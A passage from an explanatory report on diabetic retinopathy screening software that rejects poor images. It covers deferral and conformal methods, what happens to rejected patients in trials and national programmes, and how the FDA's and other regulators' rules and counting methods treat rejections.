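Suppose the software is wrong about 20% of images like this one and d is 0.1. If the expert is wrong about 5% of them, the total for deferring is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, which is below 0.20, so the rejector should defer. If a cataract clouds the picture and the expert is wrong about 18%, the total is 0.28, so the rejector should keep the software's answer. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because the expert is less accurate.

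With the cataract, however, neither reader is good enough. The patient needs a different examination, and a system that only chooses between two readers of the same photograph can't refer the patient for one. Developers have to add that option and assign it its own cost.

Sun and colleagues tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without help from AI. They pooled the radiologists' judgments into a single expert. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the pooled expert 91.9%. Choosing between the two gave 92.0%, no better than using the AI for everything. Adding a third option, an expert who could see the AI's suggestions, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

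The gain apparently came from learning which reader was better at which disease, not from recognising difficult images. A rejector given only the disease in question also reached 97.5%, and adding general image features to the best model lowered its accuracy to about 93%. Such a rejector is useful for dividing up work, but the result is little evidence that learning to defer can handle unreadable images.

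On two larger X-ray collections, choosing between the AI and an unaided expert did beat either one alone, with accuracies of about 95%. However, the AI's readings were simulated, with errors added at a rate that depended on the disease. The expert's accuracy may also change after the system is trained, for example through fatigue or a change of staff, and the right threshold changes with it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

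### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

X is a new image, Y is the true diagnosis, C(X) is the set of diagnoses for that image, and α is the share of sets allowed to leave out the true diagnosis, such as 10%. Researchers call the probability that C(X) contains Y "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of images the software answers. Calling the probability the "inclusion rate" avoids confusing the two.

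To construct the sets, developers run the trained classifier on labelled images held out from training. In a simple version, they give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis. They then find the value that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A 90% probability of disease produces a set containing only "disease", while a 50% probability produces a set containing both "disease" and "no disease", which amounts to rejecting the image.

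The guarantee does not limit selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways that software choosing between two diagnoses could include the correct one for 90% of patients. It could give 80% of patients one correct diagnosis, 10% one wrong diagnosis and 10% both. Or it could give 90% of patients both diagnoses and the other 10% a wrong one, so that every definite answer is wrong. The researchers advise against using conformal sets to decide which cases to answer, and recommend methods that control selective risk directly.

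The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested it on skin lesions, the sets included the right answer more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. The sets could also fall short of the target for poor images. If 5% of photographs were unreadable, the sets could be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 90% target overall.

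Finally, the guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used to construct the sets. Jebeli and colleagues drew both from the same collections, and inclusion rates were between 86% and 95% against a target of 90%. They did not systematically examine how many sets contained both answers, so the practical value of these sets is unclear. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction for kidney disease to a different group of patients, and the inclusion rate fell to between 22% and 25% against the same target. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee for tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals by using 1,000 labelled images from the new setting.

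Li and Yu also test the recommended action, because a set of possible diagnoses can include melanoma while the recommendation is still routine follow-up. They penalised harmful actions when constructing the sets, then used separate data to check how often severe cases received a harmful action. On chest X-rays, the rate of harmful actions fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average cost of the decisions, on the study's own scale, roughly tripled because more patients received cautious and expensive actions.

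Their method gives no guarantee when there is too little data. It made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that was rare in their data, but after correction for the many tests the researchers ran, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6%. Even a single test at 95% confidence would need 59 cases without an error to show that the rate was below 5%. Showing that fewer than 0.8% of cleared patients had the disease, the limit in the worked example at r = 0.4, would take at least 373 cleared patients with no missed cases. A separate guarantee for patients with poor photographs would need similar numbers from that group alone, and each of those patients would need a better examination to establish the correct diagnosis.

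## What happens to a patient whose images are rejected

A first rejection usually leads to another photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, about 90% of the patients whose first photographs failed still got a disease result by the end of the visit.

### Retakes and eye drops

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators at the ten practices had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. They also had to certify that they had successfully photographed ten people, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's summary of its decision. Of the 900 patients, 892 completed every procedure. Experts could not finish grading 40 of these, so the trial's main results cover 852.

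The operator had three attempts to get four acceptable photographs. If all three failed, the operator put in drops and waited until both pupils were at least 5 mm wide or 30 minutes had passed. The operator then had three more attempts before a rejection became final.

The published figures show how many retries patients needed. They add up to 100% without the 33 patients who never got a result, so they must describe the other 819. Of those, 64.7% finished on the first attempt and 23.6% needed drops. Converting the percentages to patients and adding the 33 back in gives a success rate for each attempt:

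| Attempt | Patients photographed | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without drops | 852 | 530 | 62% |
| 2, without drops | 322 | 70 | 22% |
| 3, without drops | 252 | 26 | 10% |
| 4, with drops | 226 | 161 | 71% |
| 5, with drops | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| 6, with drops | 37 | 4 | 11% |

This assumes that all 33 patients went through all six attempts. A few may not have, because, according to the FDA's summary, the 33 include patients whose output was missing.

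Trying again did not help much, but drops did. Still, 96 of the 322 patients who failed at first passed without drops, so giving drops after the first failure to save time would have blurred those patients' sight for hours unnecessarily. Patients with cataracts needed more attempts and were more likely to need drops.

Chance also plays some part in who gets rejected. In a smaller study described in the FDA's summary, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs. All five came from one person, whose other five sets passed.

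The company has since replaced the quality check. The 2022 filing that Innolitics reproduces describes a version that marks each photograph with a green tick or a red cross, and displays "exam completed" when repeated attempts have failed. The company tested the new check on stored photographs from the trial. It accepted the first set from 552 of 850 patients, compared with 533 for the old check, but the final set from only 809, compared with 819. The second comparison is slightly biased against the new check, because operators in the trial stopped taking photographs once the old check passed a patient, so there were no further photographs to test if the new check rejected that patient's last set.

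### How many of the rejected had the disease

Abràmoff and colleagues report that ten of the 33 rejected patients (30%) had more than mild retinopathy. The 2022 filing implies that five of 31 (16%) did, since it lists 198 diseased patients among those who got a result from the old version and 203 when the 31 patients that version rejected are included. Among patients with results, 24% had the disease, so the rejected patients were somewhat sicker than the rest by the first figure and somewhat healthier by the second.

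The filing doesn't explain the difference. It covers 850 patients instead of 852, but two missing patients can account for at most two of the five missing cases. The FDA's 2018 summary contains a possible clue, because it mixes two sets of figures. One set has 852 patients with an expert grade and 33 without a software result. The other has 857 with an expert grade and 38 rejected, ten of whom had the disease. Five people therefore seem to have moved from the rejected group to the group without a completed expert grade.

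If all five had counted as diseased before the move, only five diseased patients would remain among the 33. "Ten of 33" would then combine an old numerator with a new denominator, and "five of 31" would be right. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but none of the documents confirms it. Either way, the numbers are too small to show that rejected patients differ from the others.

Either count is a good reason to examine these people. Under the device's label, clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result. The label also includes a warning that a patient whose photographs are still ungradable after dilating drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

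### England's rule for poor photographs

If one photograph shows obvious bleeding and another is too dark, IDx-DR still returns "insufficient image quality", because all four have to pass.

In England, every set of photographs goes to a grader regardless of quality, and the grader records any retinopathy that is visible. Under the guidance in *Diabetic eye screening*, the result for an inadequate set then depends on what the grader saw:

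- If the grader saw no retinopathy, only the mild form, or an advanced form that is now stable, the grading software records U, for ungradable.
- If the grader saw signs of disease close to the fovea, more serious retinopathy, or active growth of new vessels, the software produces the same referral grade as it would for a good photograph.

A poor photograph can therefore be enough to detect serious disease, but not to rule it out. New vessels growing across one clear patch of retina justify a referral, but if that patch has none, there may still be some in the part nobody can see. A poor photograph that shows only mild retinopathy also gets a U, because the blur may hide something worse.

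*Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening programme whose quality scale included a "poor" category for photographs that could not have ruled out retinopathy but did show something abnormal. The programme counted these photographs as gradable.

The English guidance also tells the screener what to try while the patient is still at the camera. The screener should check the patient's position and the drops, use the camera's small-pupil setting, and take extra photographs around any cloudy area so that the clear parts can be pieced together. If the set is still inadequate, a senior grader, called a referral outcome grader, reads the screener's notes and chooses what happens next:

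- another appointment for new photographs;
- an examination with a slit lamp;
- referral to a hospital eye service;
- exclusion of one eye from screening, if staff cannot photograph it;
- exclusion of the patient from screening, if further screening or treatment would be unsuitable.

The local service then writes to the patient and the patient's GP. In Birmingham and the surrounding area, slit-lamp appointments in the screening records usually follow an ungradable result, according to *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy*. After a computer failure, the software invites the patient back automatically.

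### Eleven clinics in Thailand

The English rule relies on graders who look at every photograph. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when Google's software rejected photographs and sent patients straight to a specialist. Nurses were using the software in 11 Thai clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study tested the software's accuracy over the same period.

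Before the software arrived, the nurses took the photographs and an ophthalmologist elsewhere read them. Most nurses felt they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. When a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent an instant message and got an answer within days, occasionally within hours.

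The MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports a total wait of up to ten weeks. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients. In principle, the software could give a result in less than ten minutes.

In practice the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Each photograph also had to be uploaded for analysis, and some clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day when people had been waiting since six in the morning.

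A patient whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. In one respect, this was worse for these patients than the old arrangement, under which an ophthalmologist would have looked at the same photographs first and decided whether the trip was necessary.

The nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Editing seems riskier, because brightening a dark photograph might get it past the quality check without restoring detail the camera never captured.

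The nurses may have been right about some of the rejections. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later trial at nine Thai primary care sites. According to Brennan and colleagues, an expert panel in that trial agreed with only 64% of the software's "ungradable" ratings, so the experts could apparently read about a third of the images it rejected.

In response to what they saw, the researchers had an eye specialist review each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records, and rejection no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede credits the change with reducing unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

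In terms of Chow's rule, this lowered the penalty for a rejection without changing the threshold. The team was also considering ways to reduce rejections, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

### How many patients attend, and how long they wait

A referral helps a patient only if they go. The Pittsburgh study has the most useful figures on this, although ophthalmologists, not software, read its photographs. The programme's 31 cameras served 59 clinics, and staff took one photograph of each eye. Between 2015 and 2018 it carried out 7,733 examinations, of which 938 were indeterminate because at least one eye had no gradable photograph. The programme advised all of these patients to see an ophthalmologist.

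Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues found records of a visit within six months after 210 of the 938 indeterminate examinations (22%), compared with 182 of the 431 examinations that found vision-threatening retinopathy (42%). Patients who had a visit after an indeterminate result also took longer to go, with a median of 69 days against 46.5. The researchers searched the health system's own records, including notes and scanned reports from outside, so they probably missed some visits elsewhere. Missed visits would affect both groups and seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

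One likely reason is that "ungradable" sounds less urgent than "disease", particularly when nobody explains it. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* found that some patients learned of an ungradable result only by looking it up in an online portal. Some doctors also ordered more photographs instead of making the referral that guidelines suggest.

Some patients also forget the advice they are given. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, 28 people received referrals, nine of them because of ungradable images. The researchers reached 15 of the 28, and six of those had not followed up on the referral. Forgetting the advice was the most common reason, mentioned five times, while cost was mentioned once. These numbers are very small, but a reminder would be cheap to try.

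Delays can be much longer than in Pittsburgh. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* reports an average of 345 days between screening and an office visit, and only 35% of patients attended within a year. However, those figures cover everyone screened, including the 71% who had a negative result and therefore less need for a prompt visit.

Ungradable results also take up specialists' time. In *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, 54.9% of referrals were made because the reader could not assess at least one eye. Clinicians judged only 67.4% of the photographs readable, which the study attributed partly to staff needing more training with the camera. Patients with visible disease may have to compete for the same appointments.

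### What the examination finds

Estimates of how common disease is among patients with ungradable images vary widely, partly because studies differ in which patients they managed to examine. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* compared photographs from a hand-held camera with a reference examination, which showed which of the 412 ungradable images taken without drops came from diseased eyes. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people from an ungradable first screening to their next one. The Pittsburgh programme and the telemedicine programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives could report only on people who attended an eye examination.

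| Study | Whom or what it covers | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* | 412 ungradable images | No retinopathy 66.5%, mild 19.9%, moderate or worse 3.9% |
| *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* | 3,567 people at their next screening | No retinopathy 61.6%, retinopathy 10.0%, still ungradable 28.4% |
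| *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* | 799 people examined within a year | Any retinopathy about 34%, advanced form 2.6%, swelling at the macula 2.9% |
| Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues | People examined within a year of an indeterminate result | Any vision-threatening disease 64% |

The Pittsburgh figure looks high compared with the rest, but the study counted suspected glaucoma and macular degeneration, as well as retinopathy, as vision-threatening findings. People who had already noticed trouble with their sight may also have been more willing to make the trip, which would raise the figure.

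The hand-held camera study is the fairest comparison for retinopathy alone, because its figures don't depend on who chose to attend. Moderate or worse retinopathy was present in 5.0% of all participants, and 3.9% of the ungradable images came from participants who had it. These figures don't suggest that retinopathy was more common among patients whose images were rejected. The 3.9% could be somewhat low, however, because about a tenth of the ungradable images have no retinopathy grade in the published breakdown.

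Of the 412 ungradable images, 285 came from eyes with a clouded lens, and the reference examination found 37 eyes that needed urgent cataract surgery. An ungradable image is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong with the eye, even though it is poor evidence of retinopathy. A patient who ignores the referral because the retina is probably healthy could miss treatment for the cataract that made the image ungradable.

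In Scotland, 72% of people with an ungradable first screening got a result at the next one. The programme offers a slit-lamp examination when photographs fail, so many of these people presumably got an answer sooner. But until recently, staff did not routinely enter slit-lamp results in the central database. The researchers could see whose photographs had failed, but for most of these people they could not see what the follow-up examination found.

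### Reducing rejections in Ireland

Since so many patients never attend a second appointment, a programme may do better to prevent rejections. Ireland's national programme made a sustained attempt to do so. Patients there whose screening fails have to make another trip to a slit-lamp clinic, and there are fewer of these clinics than screening sites. Patients already miss 18.5% of ordinary screening appointments.

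Brennan and colleagues analysed 366,528 appointments with one of the programme's providers between 2018 and 2022. Over that period the share of ungradable results fell from 6.6% to 3.5%. The provider had made several changes:

- From 2019, screeners tried to take an additional photograph of each eye, to give the grader another view of the macula and disc. Ungradable results fell from 9% in March 2019 to 6% in April.
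- Also from 2019, the provider serviced cameras more often and replaced their lenses. The rate fell from 8.4% in October 2019 to 6.2% in December, and from 5.8% to 4.3% over the same months of 2021.
- Staff held regular meetings about image quality, and every screener had a quarterly review.
- From 2020, screeners could add a second kind of drop, phenylephrine, when the usual one did not widen the pupil enough.

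It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because the provider introduced them close together and had no comparison group. The monthly rate also varied a good deal on its own. It rose from 6% in April 2019 to 8.4% in October, after the provider had introduced the extra photographs. That rise is about as large as the falls the study attributes to individual changes.

Starting from 2018 also exaggerates the programme's improvement. The rate had been about 5% in 2016 and 2017, so 2018 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 5%, the improvement is about half as large, but the rate stayed below 4.5% from 2020 onwards, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

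The phenylephrine drops remain largely untested, since only seven of the audited patients with small pupils received them. The drug also requires caution in people with heart disease or high blood pressure.

Better technique cannot prevent every failure, because about half of the audited failures involved a cataract. The share of audited cases with a photograph of the front of the eye rose from 64% to 88%, which makes it easier to spot a cataract and send the patient for treatment. Until they have surgery, these patients must keep going back to the slit-lamp clinic.

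## What regulators require and how they count rejected patients

No US rule limits how many patients retinal screening software may reject. The main rule, 21 CFR 886.1100 (in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*), requires manufacturers to test their software, publish the results and train its operators, but lets them decide when an image is too poor to read.

### The US rule for retinal software

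The rule came from the FDA's decision on IDx-DR in April 2018. No similar product was on the market, so the company used the De Novo route, in which the FDA authorizes a new kind of device and writes conditions, called special controls, for later ones. Later manufacturers can use a shorter route, the 510(k), by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturers of EyeArt, AEYE-DS and the newer versions of IDx-DR all used this route.

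Several of the special controls affect how manufacturers deal with ungradable images:

- **Training:** the manufacturer must provide a programme on taking good images, and test how it affects users' performance. The FDA calls this human factors validation.
- **Clinical testing:** the manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values "across the range of available device outcomes", and examine how results vary with the operator and the camera.
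- **Labelling:** the label must explain how to get good images, warn about anything that affects their quality, and give the software's performance for each output.
- **Changes:** the manufacturer must have a protocol that describes how large a technical change could affect safety or effectiveness.

"Insufficient image quality" is one of the outcomes, so the clinical testing requirement arguably covers it. But it's unclear what the manufacturer should report for this outcome. Sensitivity and specificity normally exclude rejected patients. The gradability rate would account for them, but the eCFR text of the rule doesn't mention it.

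The FDA's 2018 summary, which Innolitics reproduces, helps explain the emphasis on training. It lists three risks to health: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to provide good enough images. The measures it lists for the third risk are labelling, training and human factors testing, which do little for a patient whose dense cataract prevents a clear image.

The company's test plan did set a target for usable images, which was for previously untrained operators to get four good photographs from at least 80% of the patients who completed the procedure. They managed 96%, but the target was low. If the software had rejected 20% of patients with disease and 20% of those without, and been just as accurate on the rest, it would have flagged only about 70% of all the patients with disease. The trial would still have met its sensitivity threshold of 85%, because it calculated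 sensitivity only from patients who got a result.

### Instructions for patients without a result

IDx-DR's label warns that a patient without a result may have sight-threatening disease, and tells clinics to retest or refer such patients immediately. It also calls for immediate referral when the software detects disease. If the software detects none, the clinic only needs to encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time. The instructions for rejected patients are therefore much closer to those for a positive result than to those for a negative one. This is sensible, since neither the patient nor the clinic has evidence that the retina is healthy.

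The federal rule does not spell out this instruction. It requires the label to warn that the software does not screen for other diseases, that it provides only a screening diagnosis and follow-up care is critical, and that it does not treat the disease. None of these warnings covers what to do with a patient who gets no diagnosis.

A warning on a label also helps only if staff remember it when a patient's images fail. A newer product, iPredict-DR, puts the instruction in the result. According to the FDA's clearance file (2026), the software first gives the operator feedback so they can retake the photographs. If the images are still too poor, the output is "Refer to eye care professional due to insufficient quality image".

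This supplies the next step that IDx-DR's output lacks. The manufacturer's summary nevertheless describes the two outputs as substantially equivalent, so the manufacturer seems able to choose whether to include the next step.

### Three ways to count in the 2022 IDx-DR update

A manufacturer could meet a legal limit on rejections by loosening the quality check, which would let through more unreadable images. The limit would also be harder to meet in clinics with many elderly patients, whichever software they used, because cataracts are more common there and can make images unreadable. Including rejected patients in the accuracy figures is another way to hold manufacturers to account, and some manufacturers already do this in their filings.

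The clearest example is IDx-DR v2.3, the version with the new quality check, which the FDA cleared in June 2022 under the number K213037. On the stored trial photographs, the old version gave a result to 819 of 850 patients and the new one to 809. The filing, available from Innolitics, reports accuracy in three ways:

| Treatment of rejected patients | Sensitivity, old version | Sensitivity, new version | Specificity, old version | Specificity, new version |
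|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.37% (173/198) | 87.69% (171/195) | 89.53% (556/621) | 90.07% (553/614) |
| Counted as wrong (worst case) | 85.22% (173/203) | 84.24% (171/203) | 85.94% (556/647) | 85.47% (553/647) |
| Counted as right (best case) | 87.68% (178/203) | 88.18% (179/203) | 89.95% (582/647) | 90.57% (586/647) |

The new version flagged 171 patients with disease, two fewer than the old version, but its sensitivity was slightly higher when rejected patients were left out. Sensitivity rose only because the new version also gave results to three fewer patients with disease, which cut the denominator from 198 to 195. Measured against all 203 patients with disease, sensitivity fell by about one percentage point. Similarly, the new version correctly cleared three fewer healthy people, but its specificity rose when rejected patients were left out.

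Best-case counting favours whichever version rejects more patients, because it counts every rejection as a correct answer. Software that rejected everyone would score 100% in the best case and 0% in the worst. The gap between best-case and worst-case sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the software rejected, which was 2.5% for the old version and 3.9% for the new one.

Some evidence also favours the new check. The new version gave ten fewer results than the old one, and five of those ten would have been wrong, whereas the old version was wrong about only 11% of all the patients it gave a result. The new check may therefore have rejected photographs on which the disease algorithm does unusually badly, as a good quality check should. But these are net figures, and some patients may have passed the new check after failing the old one, which the published totals would not show.

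The differences are also very small. Two patients out of 203 account for the whole fall in worst-case sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval for the new version runs from 78% to 89%. Using stored photographs also slightly favours the old check. The figures therefore don't show that the new version is worse in practice. But the choice of denominator reverses the ranking, and a reader who saw only the usual sensitivity would think the update had found more disease.

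The company deserves some credit for publishing all three counts. It also made the gradability rate one of the study's three main measures, alongside sensitivity and specificity.

Worst-case counting might have changed whether the original trial met its sensitivity threshold of 85.0%. The 2022 filing implies that five of the rejected patients had the disease, which would put worst-case sensitivity at 85.2% (173/203), enough to pass. The trial report gives the number as ten, and sensitivity would then be 83.2% (173/208), below the threshold.

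The FDA's 2018 summary does include a worst-case estimate, but for a different group, 35 patients without a completed expert grade. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

### Counting a rejection as a referral

Worst-case counting in effect assumes that no rejected patient goes on to get the right diagnosis, and best-case counting assumes that all do. A more realistic count, which is not in the filing, treats each rejection as a referral that only some patients attend.

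Let a be the share of rejected patients who attend, and suppose that the specialist finds the disease in everyone who has it. The old version rejected five patients with disease and the new version rejected eight, so the shares of diseased patients found are

old version: (173 + 5a) / 203

new version: (171 + 8a) / 203

The formulas give the worst-case sensitivities when no rejected patients attend their appointments (a = 0) and the best-case sensitivities when all of them do (a = 1). The two versions find equal numbers of patients when 173 + 5a = 171 + 8a, or a = 2/3. The new version therefore finds more disease only if more than two-thirds of rejected patients attend.

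Attendance may be much lower in practice. If it were 22%, the rate recorded after indeterminate examinations in Pittsburgh, the old version would find 85.8% of patients with disease and the new one 85.1%.

Specificity should also count failed images as referrals, because a healthy patient whose images fail is referred just like one whom the software flags by mistake. Only those with a correct negative result avoid a referral, so specificity is 556/647 (85.9%) for the old version and 553/647 (85.5%) for the new. These match the worst-case figures. They are a little harsh, since a referral that is unnecessary for retinopathy may still lead to treatment for a cataract.

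The calculation also assumes every patient the software flags goes to the specialist. If attendance matches the Pittsburgh rates, 42% for flagged patients and 22% for rejected ones, the old version leads to a diagnosis for 73.8 of the 203 patients with disease and the new one for 73.6, or about 36% in both cases. At these rates the choice of quality check makes almost no difference, but raising attendance could lead to many more diagnoses.

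### Comparing gradability rates between products

EyeArt's manufacturer also replaced its quality check. The FDA's clearance file (2023) describes a test of the new version, 2.2.0, on photographs of 1,281 eyes from an earlier trial. The old version had rejected 35 eyes and the new one rejected 12.

With rejected eyes left out, EyeArt's sensitivity rose from 94.4% to about 95%, an increase of less than one percentage point, like IDx-DR's. But the published counts imply that its worst-case sensitivity rose from 89.4% (168/188) to 94.7% (178/188), because the old version rejected ten eyes with disease and the new one rejected only one. IDx-DR's worst-case sensitivity fell by one point, a difference between the two updates that doesn't show up in the usual way of counting.

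The gradability rates in the clearance documents are hard to compare directly:

| System | Unit | Result on first attempt | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, old quality check | Patients | 62.7% | 96.4% |
| IDx-DR, new quality check (2022) | Patients | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| EyeArt, old quality check (2020) | Eyes | 86.6% | 97.3% |
| EyeArt, new quality check (2023) | Eyes | 88.4% | 99.1% |
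| AEYE-DS, table-top camera (2022) | Patients | 88% needed no drops | 99.1% |
| AEYE-DS, hand-held camera (2024) | Patients | 75% | 99% |

EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye, whereas IDx-DR gives a patient a result only if the photographs of both eyes pass. This makes EyeArt's rates look higher. If each eye independently had an 86.6% chance of passing on the first attempt, both would pass only 75% of the time. In practice the two eyes are not independent, because a patient with a cataract in one eye often has one in the other.

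The final rates are also hard to compare, because one counts eyes and the other counts patients. The old version of EyeArt rejected 2.7% of eyes. If patients with a rejected eye always had both rejected, that would be 2.7% of patients, and if they only ever had one rejected, it would be about 5.5%. IDx-DR's old version rejected 3.6% of patients, which falls between the two, so it is unclear from these figures which product rejected a larger share of patients.

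The rates also leave out patients whom the experts could not grade. The 2020 filing for EyeArt, which Innolitics reproduces, counts only eyes with a completed expert grade, 1,281 from a group of 1,310. The IDx-DR rate leaves out 40 of 892 patients for the same reason. Among all 892, the software's gradability rate was 96% if it gave a result to all 40 and 92% if it gave a result to none of them. The excluded patients probably include some of the hardest to photograph, since the experts could not grade them even from professional photographs taken after eye drops.

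The rejection rate also depends on how many attempts the operator is allowed. In both sets of AEYE-DS studies, the operator could submit images up to six times before the software returned "insufficient quality". In one of the two studies with the hand-held camera, 75% of patients got a result on the first attempt, according to the FDA's clearance file (2024). A busy clinic that gave up after one or two attempts would probably see far more rejections than the final 99% success rate suggests.

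How a trial counts even one rejected patient can affect whether it meets its target. In the 2022 filing for AEYE-DS, the software flagged 53 of 57 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 93%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 82%, and it was 83.3%. If one rejected patient had the disease and the trial had counted that patient as missed, sensitivity would have been 53/58. The lower end of the interval, calculated the same way, would then have been about 81.4%, below the target.

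The filing omits the number of patients the software rejected, but 462 patients had both a result and an expert grade, and a gradability rate of 99.1% is consistent with four rejections among 466. At the trial's disease rate of 12.3%, the chance that at least one of four rejected patients had the disease is roughly 40%. AEYE-DS's success on that measure depended on leaving rejected patients out, though this does not mean that the software is inaccurate.

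### FDA monitoring after sale

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report adverse events, such as injuries connected with it. The FDA's *TPLC* database, which collects records for each type of device, lists a single report for retinopathy detection software. That report is from 2025 and involves glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye.

Adverse event reports are weak evidence about the safety of rejections. Suppose the software correctly rejects a patient's images, the patient never sees a specialist, and their sight gets worse two years later. The software worked as designed, and nobody may connect the loss of sight with the screening visit, so an adverse event report is unlikely.

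Manufacturers must also maintain a quality system, a set of procedures for controlling changes and correcting faults. The FDA's 2024 letter on AEYE-DS refers to the older Quality System regulation, while its July 2026 letter on iPredict-DR refers to the newer Quality Management System Regulation, which draws on the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must review and document design changes even when those changes don't need FDA approval. A manufacturer could use this system to investigate a sudden rise in rejections, but neither letter mentions rejection rates.

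*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the final guidance on predetermined change control plans that the FDA issued in August 2025. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes its planned updates in advance and, once the FDA has accepted the plan, can make them without applying again for each one.

The IDx-DR figures suggest that such plans should not set targets only for sensitivity and specificity among patients with results. A manufacturer could then make the quality check stricter and meet both targets while flagging fewer patients with disease. A minimum gradability rate or a target for worst-case sensitivity would make this harder.

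The FDA's broader guidance on monitoring is still unfinished. The Federal Register notice *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* announced a draft that covers AI devices from design to use in clinics. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026. An undated FDA planning list puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if it has the resources. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA increasingly expects developers to monitor performance after sale for problems such as drift, a gradual change in how well a model works.

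The rejection rate would be a convenient warning sign for this kind of monitoring because a clinic can count rejections every day from the software's records. Measuring sensitivity requires experts to re-examine patients, including those the software cleared. A sudden rise in rejections might mean a dirty lens, a new member of staff or a faulty update. A fall could mean that the images have improved or that the quality check has started to accept poor ones, so someone would still need to look at a sample.

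### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, doesn't set a maximum rejection rate either. Manufacturers must show that a device performs as intended, explain its limitations in the instructions, and collect data on it after sale. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *Eyenuk Secures FDA Clearance for Additional Camera in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that EyeArt is approved in class IIb, the second-highest of the regulation's four risk classes. Manufacturers of class IIb devices must update a safety report at least once a year. The report could include rejection rates, but the regulation doesn't specifically require them.

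The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs an outside assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. Developers must describe the input data the system needs, state its accuracy, keep automatic logs and monitor the system after sale. Organisations that use such a system must make sure that the input data they control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. For a screening clinic, this could reasonably include taking usable photographs, but the Act has no rule on what should happen to a patient whose photographs are unusable. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

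In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern screening software. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to follow a plan for monitoring their devices after sale and to report serious incidents. These regulations set no limit on rejections. In England, the national screening programme issues the detailed instructions for ungradable images.

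## Rejection rates in retinal screening, and unreadable images that get through

Published rates of ungradable images in retinal screening range from under 3% to over 40%, partly because of real differences between clinics and partly because studies count differently.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

A rejection rate can be a share of images, eyes or patients. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested software on photographs from mobile clinics in Dominica. A trained grader also judged the photographs of all 587 patients. Both eyes were ungradable in 52 patients and one eye in another 20. The ungradable rate was therefore 8.9% of patients if both eyes have to fail, 12.3% of patients if one is enough, and 10.6% of eyes.

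The rejection rate can depend even more on the stage of the visit. In its main trial, IDx-DR rejected the images of 38% of patients on the first attempt but only 4% by the end of the visit, and a published rate may refer to either stage.

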